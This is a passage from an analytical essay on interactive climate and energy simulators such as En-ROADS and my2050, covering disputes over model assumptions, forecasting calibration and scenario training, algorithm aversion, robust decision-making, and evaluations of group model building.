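The designers also chose what users would see. A thermometer showed emissions and an indicator showed whether energy supply matched demand, but nothing showed what a future would cost. More than 90 percent of the volunteers wanted extra insulation in at least three quarters of homes. Allen and Chatterton suspect the figure would have been considerably lower if homeowners had been expected to pay. A graph of household bills might well have changed which futures people submitted, even with the same equations for emissions.

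Users could also misread the effects they did see. Electric cars and electric heating cut emissions substantially only if the electricity is clean. A user who tried the electric car slider first, while the system still used a lot of coal and gas, might have seen the thermometer barely move and decided that electric cars were useless. Allen and Chatterton suggest that users may have misjudged sliders this way, but their analysis covers what people chose, not why.

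### Wood, reactors and reflected sunlight

En-ROADS gives users far more freedom than my2050. They don't have to reach a target, and they can change many of the model's assumptions in the advanced settings. But the developers still had to decide how each technology works in the model, and some experts disagree with their choices.

The best documented dispute is about burning wood. Wood releases its carbon as soon as it burns, and new trees need decades to absorb the same amount. In 2018, three researchers on the En-ROADS team modelled what happens when British and European power stations replace coal with wood pellets from forests in the southern United States. They found that the switch can worsen climate change for many decades, as Climate Interactive's *Research using wood instead of coal for electricity worsens climate change* reports.

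Prisley, Gaudreault and colleagues, in *Comment on ‘Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?’*, objected that many assumptions in the main wood scenario "are not realistic and therefore are not informative". Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga (2018), in *Reply to comment on ‘Does replacing coal with wood lower CO₂ emissions?’*, answered that the critique contained several errors and that their results held up under the harvesting and land management practices the critics preferred. If so, the reply is strong, because the critics' preferred inputs lead to the same conclusion. But it cannot settle a disagreement about the equations, since both sets of inputs went through the same model.

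The dispute carries over into En-ROADS. Siegel and colleagues write that larger climate-economy models typically use lower values for net emissions from bioenergy than En-ROADS does. En-ROADS also includes the carbon dioxide from burning plants in its net emissions, while the larger models appear to leave it out. The developers publish the comparison under both definitions, so a careful reader can see how much of the gap comes from the definition. Someone who only moves the bioenergy slider would have no reason to suspect a dispute.

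The simulator's treatment of nuclear power has also drawn complaints. Gene Preston, who has filed comments on grid planning with the Texas utility regulator, tried to build a nuclear future in the simulator and listed his objections in *EN ROADS* (Preston, 2023). He found that the model made full use of nuclear power only with a very high carbon price, and called this "a programmed bias against nuclear power". He also objected that nuclear power could not supply more than half of all energy in the model. He thought the lack of transmission lines and of an hour-by-hour simulation of the grid made wind and solar look easier to expand than they are.

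Climate Interactive's *Bloomberg Green Builds an Interactive Article with En-ROADS* attributes the small effect of a nuclear subsidy in the model to competition between clean sources and a rise in energy use, which also weaken a subsidy for renewables. Old plants also retire slowly, with only about 3 percent of coal, oil and gas infrastructure retired each year without other policies, according to Climate Interactive. Since renewables face the same limits, the weak effect of a nuclear subsidy is not in itself a sign of bias.

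Preston's point about the grid is harder to dismiss. A model that advances in 45-day steps cannot show a windless evening. It can allow for such evenings by making wind and solar more expensive, and if the added cost is about right, the totals for the century may be fine. But users can't judge from the sliders whether the added cost is right.

The nuclear slider sets a tax or subsidy of up to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which changes the cost by up to 60 percent, according to Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS User Guide*. Preston thinks that nuclear power mainly needs "cooperation instead of confrontation", and a user who agrees has to express that view as a subsidy. Climate Interactive advises users to simulate small modular reactors, which are compact reactors meant for factory production, with the slider for new zero-carbon energy instead of the one labelled "Nuclear". There, users can choose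 when a breakthrough happens, how its initial cost compares with that of coal, and how long it takes to scale up.

En-ROADS leaves out solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. Climate Interactive's *How do I simulate geoengineering such as solar radiation management* says that the risks are poorly understood and that the developers are "not ready to add" it. It suggests that users lower the model's climate sensitivity instead. This produces a cooler century, but it represents a planet that naturally warms less rather than a programme that a government has to pay for and keep running.

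There is a good case for omitting a geoengineering slider. The slider would show the temperature falling but not the harms that nobody knows how to model, so it might make geoengineering look better than it is. But omitting it also influences users, because those searching for a way to 1.5°C will not come across an option that some of them would want to discuss, even if only to reject it.

In *Not just playing*, Vervoort, Milkoreit and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that simulation game designers who want to influence policy "inevitably enter political arenas" and are responsible for understanding and managing that influence. They studied a game about a food policy council in Kyoto and another about climate tipping points for people involved in UN negotiations. Their proposed principles cover the designers' own purpose and position, who benefits from a game, and the politics of its features.

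Vervoort and colleagues want designers to make games that deliberately affect present-day planning, rather than stay out of politics, because they think such games are more useful. That seems right when players know the game's purpose. It is riskier when people take a tool's results as neutral science, since a designer who hopes to promote a policy may be quicker to notice a missing feature that would make the policy look better than one that would make it look worse.

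### Learning the model or learning about the world

After the En-ROADS workshops in the 2026 study, many more people named a carbon price among the most effective policies, and far fewer named tree planting. Their answers had moved towards the model's results, in which a high carbon price has a large effect and planting trees has little. When researchers score knowledge by agreement with a model, a higher score shows that people learned about the model, and about the world only so far as the model is right.

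A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Take a test of true-or-false questions in which the model gives the right answer to a share q of them. Suppose that a session raises people's agreement with the model by an amount G, and that they pick up its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. On questions where the model is wrong, each step towards it is a step away from the truth, so the real gain is

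real gain = (2q − 1) × G

If the model answers 90 percent of the questions correctly, four fifths of the measured gain is real. If it answers half of them correctly, people have learned nothing on balance, however high their scores are.

An influential model from the 1980s wrongly predicted a dramatic expansion of nuclear power. University of Reading's *Nuclear expansion failure shows simulations require change* describes a 2023 study of the model, which found that simulations behind energy policy had unreliable assumptions built into them. If members of the public had used sliders to explore that model, they might have expected hundreds of new reactors, and a quiz based on the model would have measured this as learning.

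The objection does not undermine every result. In the Swiss experiment with electricity scenarios, the researchers scored both groups against the same simple model. Even if that model was poor, comparing the groups still shows which format made its contents easier to find. The objection also does not affect the carbon dioxide question in the World Climate surveys, because the bathtub analogy does not depend on C-ROADS.

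### The reply from validation

Developers can reply that they have tested the model, so learning how it behaves is a fair way to learn about the world. According to *En-ROADS Simulator Science*, Climate Interactive calibrates En-ROADS "against history and projections". Siegel and colleagues also compare it with three larger models whose scenarios a network of central banks uses to study climate risk. Under similar conditions, its results are on average as close to the larger models' results as those are to one another.

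This is useful evidence against gross errors, but Siegel and colleagues say that the comparisons are "not fully independent validation tests". They use other models to check that En-ROADS is plausible while they build it, although they say they don't tune its parameters to match. The larger models' exact inputs are also unpublished, so the En-ROADS team adjusted settings such as the carbon price and deforestation until its results followed the same broad trends. A close match after such adjustments shows that En-ROADS can reproduce those futures, but it is weaker evidence that the models would agree about the effect of a new policy.

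An average can also hide a disagreement about one technology, as it does for bioenergy. Someone checking whether En-ROADS is fair to nuclear power should look at the graph for nuclear power alone.

Agreement with the past is better evidence, but it has limits. In the doubling example, the three versions fit the first two doublings almost equally well but give very different dates for the tenth. Thompson and Smith divide forecasting problems into two kinds for this reason. A weather forecaster makes a new forecast every few hours and soon finds out whether it was right, which builds a record of how reliable the model is. Nobody will know whether a forecast for 2100 was right until long after the model that made it has gone out of use; En-ROADS, for example, is updated almost every month.

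Developers could still test parts of such a model. They might save this year's version and, in 2030, compare what it implied about solar power or coal with what happened. A mismatch would be a useful warning, though a match would not prove that the model is right about the end of the century.

Thompson and Smith recommend that experts judge how far to trust a model on anything that nobody can test in time, and state that judgment openly. Their example is the UN climate panel's 2013 report. Ninety percent of the climate models' results for temperature in 2100 fell within a certain range, but the panel's experts gave only about a two-thirds chance that the real temperature would fall inside it, because they knew the models were imperfect. Thompson and Smith argue that anyone who presents a model's output without such a correction is implicitly judging its structure to be perfect.

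They also argue that a model has to be good enough for a particular purpose, which suggests judging each of a simulator's lessons separately. A teacher can check that power stations last for decades without relying on a model of the economy. The lesson that new forests help slowly is also fairly secure, because trees take a long time to grow. The lesson that a carbon price is among the most effective policies depends on much more, including the equations for how companies and households respond to prices.

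Which policies participants pick may also depend on the sliders' ranges. If the carbon price slider had stopped at $50 a ton instead of $250, the maximum carbon price would have looked much weaker next to the other policies at their maximum settings, and fewer participants might have picked it.

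## Calibration and choice under uncertainty

A quiz based on a simulator's results mostly shows whether people learned the model. Forecasts allow a stricter test, because researchers can score them against what happens without assuming any model is right.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of how accurate probability forecasts are is the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.

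Suppose someone gives each of ten events a 70 percent chance, and six of them happen. Each event that happens adds (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and each one that doesn't adds 0.7², or 0.49. The average is

(6 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.25

Forecasts of 60 percent would have scored only slightly better, at 0.24. But the forecaster's 0.25 is also the score for saying 50 percent every time, so the forecaster did no better than someone who knew nothing about the ten events.

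The forecasts of 60 percent are perfectly calibrated, since 60 percent of the events happened. They are still not very useful, because they don't separate the six events that happened from the four that didn't. Another forecaster might give five of the events an 80 percent chance, and be right about four, and give the other five a 40 percent chance, of which two happen. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they score 0.20. The additional skill is called resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score combines the two:

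Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

| Forecasts for the ten events | Calibration error | Resolution | Variability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Variability depends on the events, not the forecaster. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more.

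Confidence is how sure a person feels. People are overconfident when their probabilities are more extreme than their past accuracy justifies. If a session with En-ROADS leaves someone surer about the temperature in 2100, their calibration has improved only if they were underconfident before, which is uncommon.

### Simulator users' forecasts

The evaluations of World Climate and En-ROADS, and the experiment with my2050, measured knowledge, attitudes and policy choices. None scored participants' probability forecasts against actual events, so they give no direct evidence about whether using a simulator makes people better or worse at forecasting.

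This is partly because forecasts for 2100 take so long to score. The well-calibrated groups that Mellers and colleagues mention, such as expert bridge players estimating their chances of making a contract and people who bet on horses, all get regular, clear feedback. Researchers could ask simulator users about events a few months away, but for now the nearest evidence comes from experiments on scenarios, simulated odds and adjustable forecasts.

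### Scenario training and probability training

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began sponsoring a forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams taking part, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and asked them for probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could change their forecasts until a question closed.

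In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw others' forecasts, or worked in teams. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes.

The scenario training is closer than the probability training to what people do with a simulator. It taught forecasters to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. The probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

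Both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped more. The table shows Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month, as a simple average of the three working arrangements. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so for a yes-or-no question these figures are twice what they would be on the scale above.

| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
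|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Almost all of the gain from scenario training came in the first week, while probability training cut the score by more than a tenth in every period. Perhaps imagining more possibilities helps most before much news has arrived, and later the news shows which ones matter. But the researchers did not test this difference in timing, and it could be chance.

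The scenario training also included warnings against predicting too much change and against giving a set of competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, so the whole gain can't be credited to imagining futures. These warnings might explain most of it. A simulator usually comes without them, and it also doesn't provide a list of past cases to compare the future with, which probability training emphasises.

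Training improved both calibration and resolution. All the groups remained somewhat overconfident, especially the untrained forecasters. Forecasts of 100 percent made early while a question was open were right only about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for those made late. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to the many people who made a forecast and never updated it.

*Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which covers all four years of the tournament, reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. The benefits lasted for the eight to ten months of each tournament year. So if a simulator session didn't help, the reason would probably not be that forecasting skills take years to acquire.

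One question from the first year shows why a single outcome is poor evidence about a forecaster. In September 2011, the tournament asked whether government forces would be in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, roughly the base rate for such clashes over four months, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, about what a constant forecast of 15 percent would earn. Untrained people who worked alone did better, since lower scores are better, with 1.31, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 19 percent.

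The trained teams did worse here, but their method was probably still better, because events with a 15 percent chance happen about one time in seven. Judging a simulator by whether one of its projections came true risks the same mistake as judging the teams' method by this one result.

### Probabilities that add up to 158 percent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested what happens when experts imagine scenarios without such warnings. In experiments from his 2005 book, which the economist Bryan Caplan summarises for Econlib (2006), Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

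Exactly one of the possible outcomes for Canada will come true, so their probabilities should add up to 100 percent. Probabilities that add up to 158 percent are too high on average by more than half, whichever outcome occurs.

Their forecasts also became less accurate, because the exercise raised the probabilities they gave to events that did not happen. This loss of accuracy depends more on luck, since some of the same experts would have looked far-sighted if Canada had broken up.

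Tetlock divides forecasters into hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better. The exercise most misled the foxes who specialised in the topic. They may have known enough to make each story convincing, while the hedgehogs dismissed the stories that didn't fit their theory.

Tetlock's explanation is that as people follow one path in detail, it becomes harder "to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The same thing could happen in a simulator. Suppose a user wonders whether renewables or nuclear power will supply most of a country's electricity in 2050, or neither. They build a scenario for each outcome, and each scenario, while it is on the screen, makes its outcome seem 20 percentage points more likely:

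| Main source of electricity | Before | After exploring each one | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Nuclear power | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Neither | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 160% | 100% |

The total reaches 160 percent without the user intending it, because they raise each scenario's probability when they look at it and don't go back to lower the others.

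Dividing by 1.6 brings the total back to 100 percent but leaves the estimates distorted. The most likely outcome has fallen from 60 to 50 percent, and the other two have risen from 20 to 25, although the user has learned nothing new about the country. Equal increases raise unlikely outcomes by a larger proportion, so exploring every branch tends to move people towards treating all branches as equally likely.

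A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. If the nuclear future requires cheap reactors, public support and a high carbon price, and each has a 50 percent chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. In a simulator, the user sets all three in a few seconds and sees a future in which they all hold. There seems to be a real risk that users will overestimate the chance of that future, but the En-ROADS and my2050 studies did not test for this.

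*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports a related mistake among professional intelligence analysts. They tended to show unpacking effects, in which the total probability of an event changes when people judge its parts separately. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that intelligence services teach for weighing rival explanations, did not make them more accurate. But the average error fell by 61 percent when the researchers adjusted the probabilities to add up properly and then averaged them across analysts.

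That figure covers both steps, and someone using a simulator alone has no colleagues' estimates to average with their own. Still, a tool that asks users for probabilities can easily check whether they add up correctly and ask users to reconsider.

### When inflated probabilities help

Many people state ranges that are too narrow. A manager might be 90 percent sure that next year's sales will fall between 100 and 120 units, when such ranges contain the true figure only half the time. If the manager imagines a boom and a collapse and gives both too much weight, the range might widen to between 80 and 140. The wider range will contain the true figure more often, even though the manager widened it for poor reasons.

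In 1993, Schoemaker proposed this as the main psychological benefit of scenario planning, in which companies write several stories about the future and prepare for each. He ran two experiments on how scenarios affect people's confidence ranges and two on whether people's beliefs are logically consistent. He concluded that scenarios seem to use one set of biases, such as the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, to counteract another, such as overconfidence.

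If this is right, the experts' 158 percent and the manager's better range have the same cause. It would help someone who has given too little thought to extreme outcomes, but harm someone whose probabilities were already about right, or at least added up to 100 percent, as the experts' had.

There is also no reason to expect the two biases to cancel exactly. Widening a range improves calibration only until the range contains the answer as often as the person said it would. Widening it further only makes it vaguer. The correction also does not always appear. In the experiment with Turkish business students, best-case and worst-case scenarios did not reduce overconfidence at all. Those students had 20 weeks of sales figures, so they may have had less reason to widen their ranges than someone planning for a new market.

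### Learning odds from many runs

A simulator could counter inflated probabilities by running the model many times and counting how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a tool draws random values for each uncertain input, from ranges the user finds plausible, and runs the electricity model 1,000 times. Renewables win in 610 runs, nuclear power in 90 and neither in 300. Because the counts must add up to 1,000, one outcome can gain runs only if another loses them.

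Random sampling differs from exploring by hand because the user doesn't choose the runs. If someone builds ten scenarios and four use nuclear power, that share reflects only their interest in nuclear power. In a random sample, how often a future appears depends on how likely the inputs make it.

The sample of runs has to be large enough for unlikely outcomes to appear. An outcome with a 5 percent chance of occurring in each run has about a 36 percent chance of not appearing in 20 runs, and a user who watches only those runs may decide that it can't happen. With 100 runs, the chance of missing it falls below 1 percent.

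People seem to be good at learning odds from experience. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, studied when people judge probabilities better from experience than from a description. People can judge well from a description they understand, or from "kind" experience, which shows the odds without distortion. When experience is misleading, or "wicked", they should rely on a clear description instead.

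*Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, a working paper by Soyer, reports two experiments. In one, people with different amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems, with and without watching simulated outcomes one after another. In the other, participants used the results of a statistical analysis to make investment decisions. After watching the simulated outcomes, even people with no statistical training made accurate inferences, and many preferred this format.

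The Monty Hall problem shows why simulation works. A prize is behind one of three doors. A player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the player a chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference, and many resist the proof even after reading it. Someone who plays 30 simulated games and always switches will win about 20 of them, and can notice the advantage without a proof.

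The results look better than those of the risk simulator that Lejarraga and colleagues tested, which changed neither people's investments nor how they saw the risk. The difference may be due to the tasks. Most people get probability puzzles wrong, and a few dozen trials can correct the mistake, but people choosing between a safe deposit and a risky stock may have had no such mistake to correct.

Both results are also limited in what they can show about long-run futures. A Monty Hall simulation gives the true odds because the programmer knows the rules. Nobody knows the rules for electricity in 2050, and all 1,000 runs share any mistakes in the model. Under Hogarth and Soyer's distinction, a large sample from a bad model is wicked experience. It might be worse than a few scenarios because a count of 90 in 1,000 looks like a measurement.

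### Forecasts that people can adjust

People often refuse to use a statistical model after learning that it makes mistakes, even if they would make bigger ones themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are much more willing to use such a model if they can change its forecasts a little.

In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, from 0 for the lowest to 100 for the highest. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model used the same facts and missed by 17.5 points on average. Three of the four groups then chose between relying on the model and relying on themselves:

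- When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose it.
- When they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked, 73 percent chose it.
- When they could change every forecast by up to 10 points, 76 percent chose it.

The fourth group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it however they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8 points on average. The average difference was 19 points in the group that had to either accept or reject the model's forecasts, whose members all wrote down their own without seeing the model's. Seeing the model's forecast first seems to have pulled the fourth group's answers toward it, as a starting position does, but here that made people more accurate because the model was better than they were.

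The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second study, with 816 online workers, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, the shares were 71, 71 and 68 percent. Most people changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those allowed 2 points changed them by 1.3 on average.

The groups who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more money. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the gain to more people using the model, and they cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made a model's forecasts worse. The gain therefore does not show that participants had learned to forecast or that their adjustments were good. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model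 forecast better than they did.

The benefit therefore depends on the quality of the model. Suppose people miss by 15 points on average when they forecast alone, and the chance to adjust a model raises the share who rely on it from 32 to 76 percent. Ignoring any effect of the adjustments on accuracy, the average error falls from 13.4 to 11.2 points if the model misses by 10 points, but rises from 16.6 to 18.8 if it misses by 20. Users would be equally willing to rely on either model, and someone forecasting for 2050 cannot check which kind they have.

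Sliders might make people more willing to accept a simulator in the same way, but this is uncertain because sliders change a model's inputs, whereas people in these studies changed the forecast directly and could correct a number that looked wrong to them. Those people also knew how large the model's errors had been. In the Swiss experiment with electricity scenarios, people with 13 sliders reported no more trust than people with four fixed pictures.

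### Choosing without agreed probabilities

People sometimes have to choose before anyone can settle the probabilities. A fishing authority, for instance, might have to set its rules for the next decade while its scientists disagree about how likely the fish stock is to collapse. The table gives invented payoffs for two policies, combining the catch and the health of the stock in one number:

| Policy | Stock grows fast | Stock stays normal | Stock collapses |
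|---|---|---|---|
| High fixed quota | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Quota that follows the stock | 70 | 55 | 40 |

One scientist gives the three futures chances of 50, 40 and 10 percent, which makes the fixed quota worth 74 on average and the flexible one 61. Another gives them 20, 40 and 40 percent, and the averages become 44 for the fixed quota and 52 for the flexible one. These averages won't help the authority choose a quota if it can't decide which scientist to believe.

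Another option is to look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures. If any result above 35 is acceptable, the flexible quota succeeds in all three futures and the fixed quota fails in one. The flexible quota also has the smaller maximum regret, which is the furthest a policy can fall short of the best choice in the same future. It falls at most 30 points short, when the stock grows fast, while the fixed quota falls 40 points short if the stock collapses.

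In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), participants had to recommend a fishery-management strategy that would meet several objectives under a great deal of uncertainty. Everyone used a decision tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of options. One version of the tool presented best-estimate probabilities and the other presented alternative scenarios, according to the Center for Climate Systems Research's project description, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*.

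People who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often than people who saw forecasts, although both groups explored the options in much the same way. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to the worst futures.

Both groups had an interactive tool and used it in similar ways, so the difference between them came from how the tool described the uncertainty rather than from exploring. The forecast group also tried many options, which gives designers reason to doubt that exploring alone will lead people to robust strategies.

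The experiment does not show that scenarios made people reason better. The project description calls finding the successful adaptive strategy the "right" decision, which is a fair standard in a task built around deep uncertainty. But someone who trusts a forecast of 50, 40 and 10 percent has a good reason to pick the fixed quota, since they would give up 13 points on average by choosing the flexible one. The flexible quota protects against a collapse of the fish stock, and whether that protection is worth the lost points depends on how good the forecast is and how much the authority wants to avoid a collapse.

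Participants who focused more on the worst case might also have overestimated its probability, as Tetlock's experts did. A participant who came to think the collapse was four times as likely as it was would choose the flexible quota for a bad reason. Researchers could check this by asking participants for their probabilities as well as their choice. If the scenario group chose the flexible quota while still giving the collapse a 10 percent chance, its members would be deliberately trading some gain for safety.

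The argument for robustness has a practical advantage over a better forecast. The two scientists can keep disagreeing about the chance of a collapse while agreeing that the flexible quota is acceptable in every future either of them considers possible.

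## Deliberation with a shared model

Two scientists who accept the same fishing quota while disagreeing about the fish have reached a consensus, because they agree on what to do. Other people still want different things after a discussion but agree on which options are open, which facts are in doubt, and which of the other side's values are reasonable to hold. Political theorists call this second kind of agreement meta-consensus.

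The claim that a shared model shows people where they disagree is a claim about meta-consensus. A workshop could produce meta-consensus without changing anyone's vote. Unanimous votes could also occur without it, for example if junior staff go along with their manager.

### Signs of good deliberation

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons before they decide. Researchers can't see the weighing, but they can look for signs of it, such as whether people give reasons for their positions and whether they can state an opposing view fairly. Someone who holds that view is the best judge of fairness, so researchers could ask each side to write the other's case and let the other side grade it. When people change their minds, researchers can ask why and check whether anyone mentioned that reason in the session.

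People cannot always say why their thinking changed, or even notice that it did. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies of people who built or used models. It cites *Modeling as persuasion* (Rouwette and colleagues, 2011), which cautions that workshop participants often don't recognise that their picture of the system has changed. If so, interviews will miss some changes of mind, and some of the reasons people give will be guesses.

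Researchers have more often measured whether people's pictures of a system become alike. Each participant draws a diagram of causes and effects, and the researchers compare the diagrams. One simple measure is

similarity = links that both people drew / links that at least one of them drew

If one person draws 10 links and another draws 8, and 6 are the same, they drew 12 different links in total, so the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. O'Neill and colleagues report that different similarity measures can lead to inconsistent conclusions about the same diagrams.

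Similarity can also rise because people are conforming rather than because they understand each other, as O'Neill and colleagues point out. Asking them again in private a week later would help to distinguish the two. Even a perfect similarity score would not show whether people agree on what to do, since a farmer and a conservationist could draw identical diagrams of a lake and still want the water at different levels.

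Only five of the 32 studies measured consensus or shared understanding, and none of those five measured how well the groups' decisions performed.

### Five steps of a modelling workshop

In group model building, a form of participatory modelling, a facilitator helps a group combine its members' knowledge into one model. A real dispute can show how this might work. In *Does interactive visualisation increase stakeholders' understanding?*, Otinpong, Charters and colleagues describe Te Waihora/Lake Ellesmere, a shallow New Zealand lake separated from the Pacific by a narrow spit. People occasionally open the lake to the sea to keep it from flooding the surrounding farms. High water covers pasture but suits recreational fishing and duck shooting, and the people involved disagree about the right level. Suppose they hold a workshop to build a shared model.

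To name the model's variables, the facilitator asks everyone to write down silently what matters about the lake, then collects one item from each person in turn. This lets someone who would never interrupt the head of a farming group get "fish numbers" onto the list. But disagreements can be lost when the facilitator tidies the list. If "ducks" and "rare wading birds" become "bird life", a hunter and a conservationist may both be satisfied with the label even though they want different things.

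The group draws arrows between the variables to show which affects which. A higher lake floods more pasture, flooding increases the pressure to open the lake, and opening it lowers the water. These arrows form a feedback loop, and the whole drawing is called a causal loop diagram.

Disputes about causes probably surface most easily while a group is drawing the causal diagram, because each arrow is a claim that someone can deny. But facilitators usually add only links that the whole group accepts. If the farmers deny that high water helps wading birds, the arrow may stay off the diagram, and a later reader can't tell whether the group argued about it or never thought of it. Recording the rejected arrows in another colour would keep a record of the disagreement.

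Two people can accept a diagram's arrow from water to birds while one expects 10 more breeding pairs and the other 200. They find this out only if the group puts numbers on the arrows, and many workshops stop at the diagram. When a group does add numbers, the modeller may choose them between meetings, so participants see a single figure and may not learn that they disagree.

The group makes a prediction before each run of the model, as in an En-ROADS workshop. If two people disagree about a number, the facilitator can run the model with each person's value. Sometimes both runs lead to the same choice, and the group can stop arguing about the number.

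**Discussing surprises.** When a model gives a surprising result, either the model or the group's expectation is wrong. Discussing the result is useful as long as the group considers both possibilities, rather than assuming the computer must be right or adjusting the model until it gives the result they expected.

People who use a finished simulator such as En-ROADS join at the fourth step, so they can dispute an input but not the model's structure. Building a model should therefore reveal more kinds of disagreement than using one. But this is mostly untested, because only three of the 32 studies that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed had people both build models and use existing ones.

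### Evaluations of group model building

Many organisations have tried group model building. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom identified 107 cases in their review, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002). Scott, Cavana and Cameron counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987 in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building* (2016). They found some evidence that the method supports communication and consensus better than traditional facilitation does.

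Scott and colleagues also wanted researchers to add more objective measures to their surveys. That seems right, since politeness may inflate participants' ratings, as it may in the World Climate surveys. Rouwette and colleagues were more sceptical in their 2011 paper. O'Neill and colleagues quote them as finding "no clear evidence for the effectiveness of group model building".

The most interesting result for meta-consensus comes from two 1996 evaluations, by Vennix and colleagues and by Huz and colleagues, both summarised by Shields in *An Experimental Investigation Comparing the Effects of Case Study, Management Flight Simulator*. After building a diagram together, participants agreed more about the system's goals and what the problem was, but no more than before about what to do. Participants in the Vennix study said they had gained insight but that their opinions hadn't changed much,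 yet their workbooks listed more variables and new relationships between them.

This result is roughly what one would expect if the model had clarified the dispute without changing people's priorities, though an evaluator looking for consensus would find it disappointing. It doesn't prove meta-consensus, because people can agree on a problem without being able to explain why a colleague wants another solution.

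### Controlled experiments

McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues compared modelling with ordinary meetings in an experiment with 130 business students (*Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*). Groups of five played the managers of the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine with falling profits. Each student had information the others lacked and was told to promote their own department's interests while looking for a solution with the group. A facilitator helped 13 of the groups draw a causal loop diagram, while the other 13 held a normal discussion chaired by one of the students.

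After an hour, each group chose its policies, and the researchers ran them through a simulation of the magazine. The modelling groups' policies did not do significantly better, and their members did not rate the discussion significantly higher or feel more satisfied with it.

This is a fair test of one hour of modelling, but real projects often take several meetings. With 13 groups on each side, the test of the policies could reliably have detected only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

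A later experiment, reported in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building* (McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2018), used the same magazine to test the diagram itself. It compared students who drew a causal loop diagram, students who received a finished one, students who received a finished one along with everybody's information, and a control group that had only notes from a meeting. Using a diagram had no effect on how well students understood the structure of the problem, how much importance they gave to the critical information, or how confident they felt.

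But among the students who drew their own diagram, those who understood more also tended to be more confident. Perhaps drawing a diagram makes people notice what they don't understand. That would be useful in a discussion, where the most confident person often gets the most attention.

The 93 students in the experiment worked alone and imagined that they belonged to a group, according to *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, a conference abstract about the study. A diagram on a wall may help mainly because people can point at an arrow and tell each other that it is wrong, which the experiment did not allow. The result counts against the idea that diagrams improve individual understanding, but it provides little evidence about whether they improve arguments.

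*Experimental Comparison of System Dynamics versus Traditional Facilitation* reports a test in a real process with people affected by the decision. System dynamics led to better decisions than standard facilitation, but participants were less satisfied with the procedure. Judging the methods by a satisfaction survey would therefore have favored the worse one. Participants may have found it unpleasant to defend each assumption in front of people who disagreed with them, although this may also have helped improve their decisions.

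### Landscapes and lakes

Interactive maps and virtual landscapes let planners respond to a discussion as it happens. In *From Information to Participation*, Schroth (2007) studied workshops on tourism, farming and forestry in Entlebuch, a UNESCO biosphere reserve in central Switzerland. He observed the discussions, interviewed facilitators and held group discussions about the tools.

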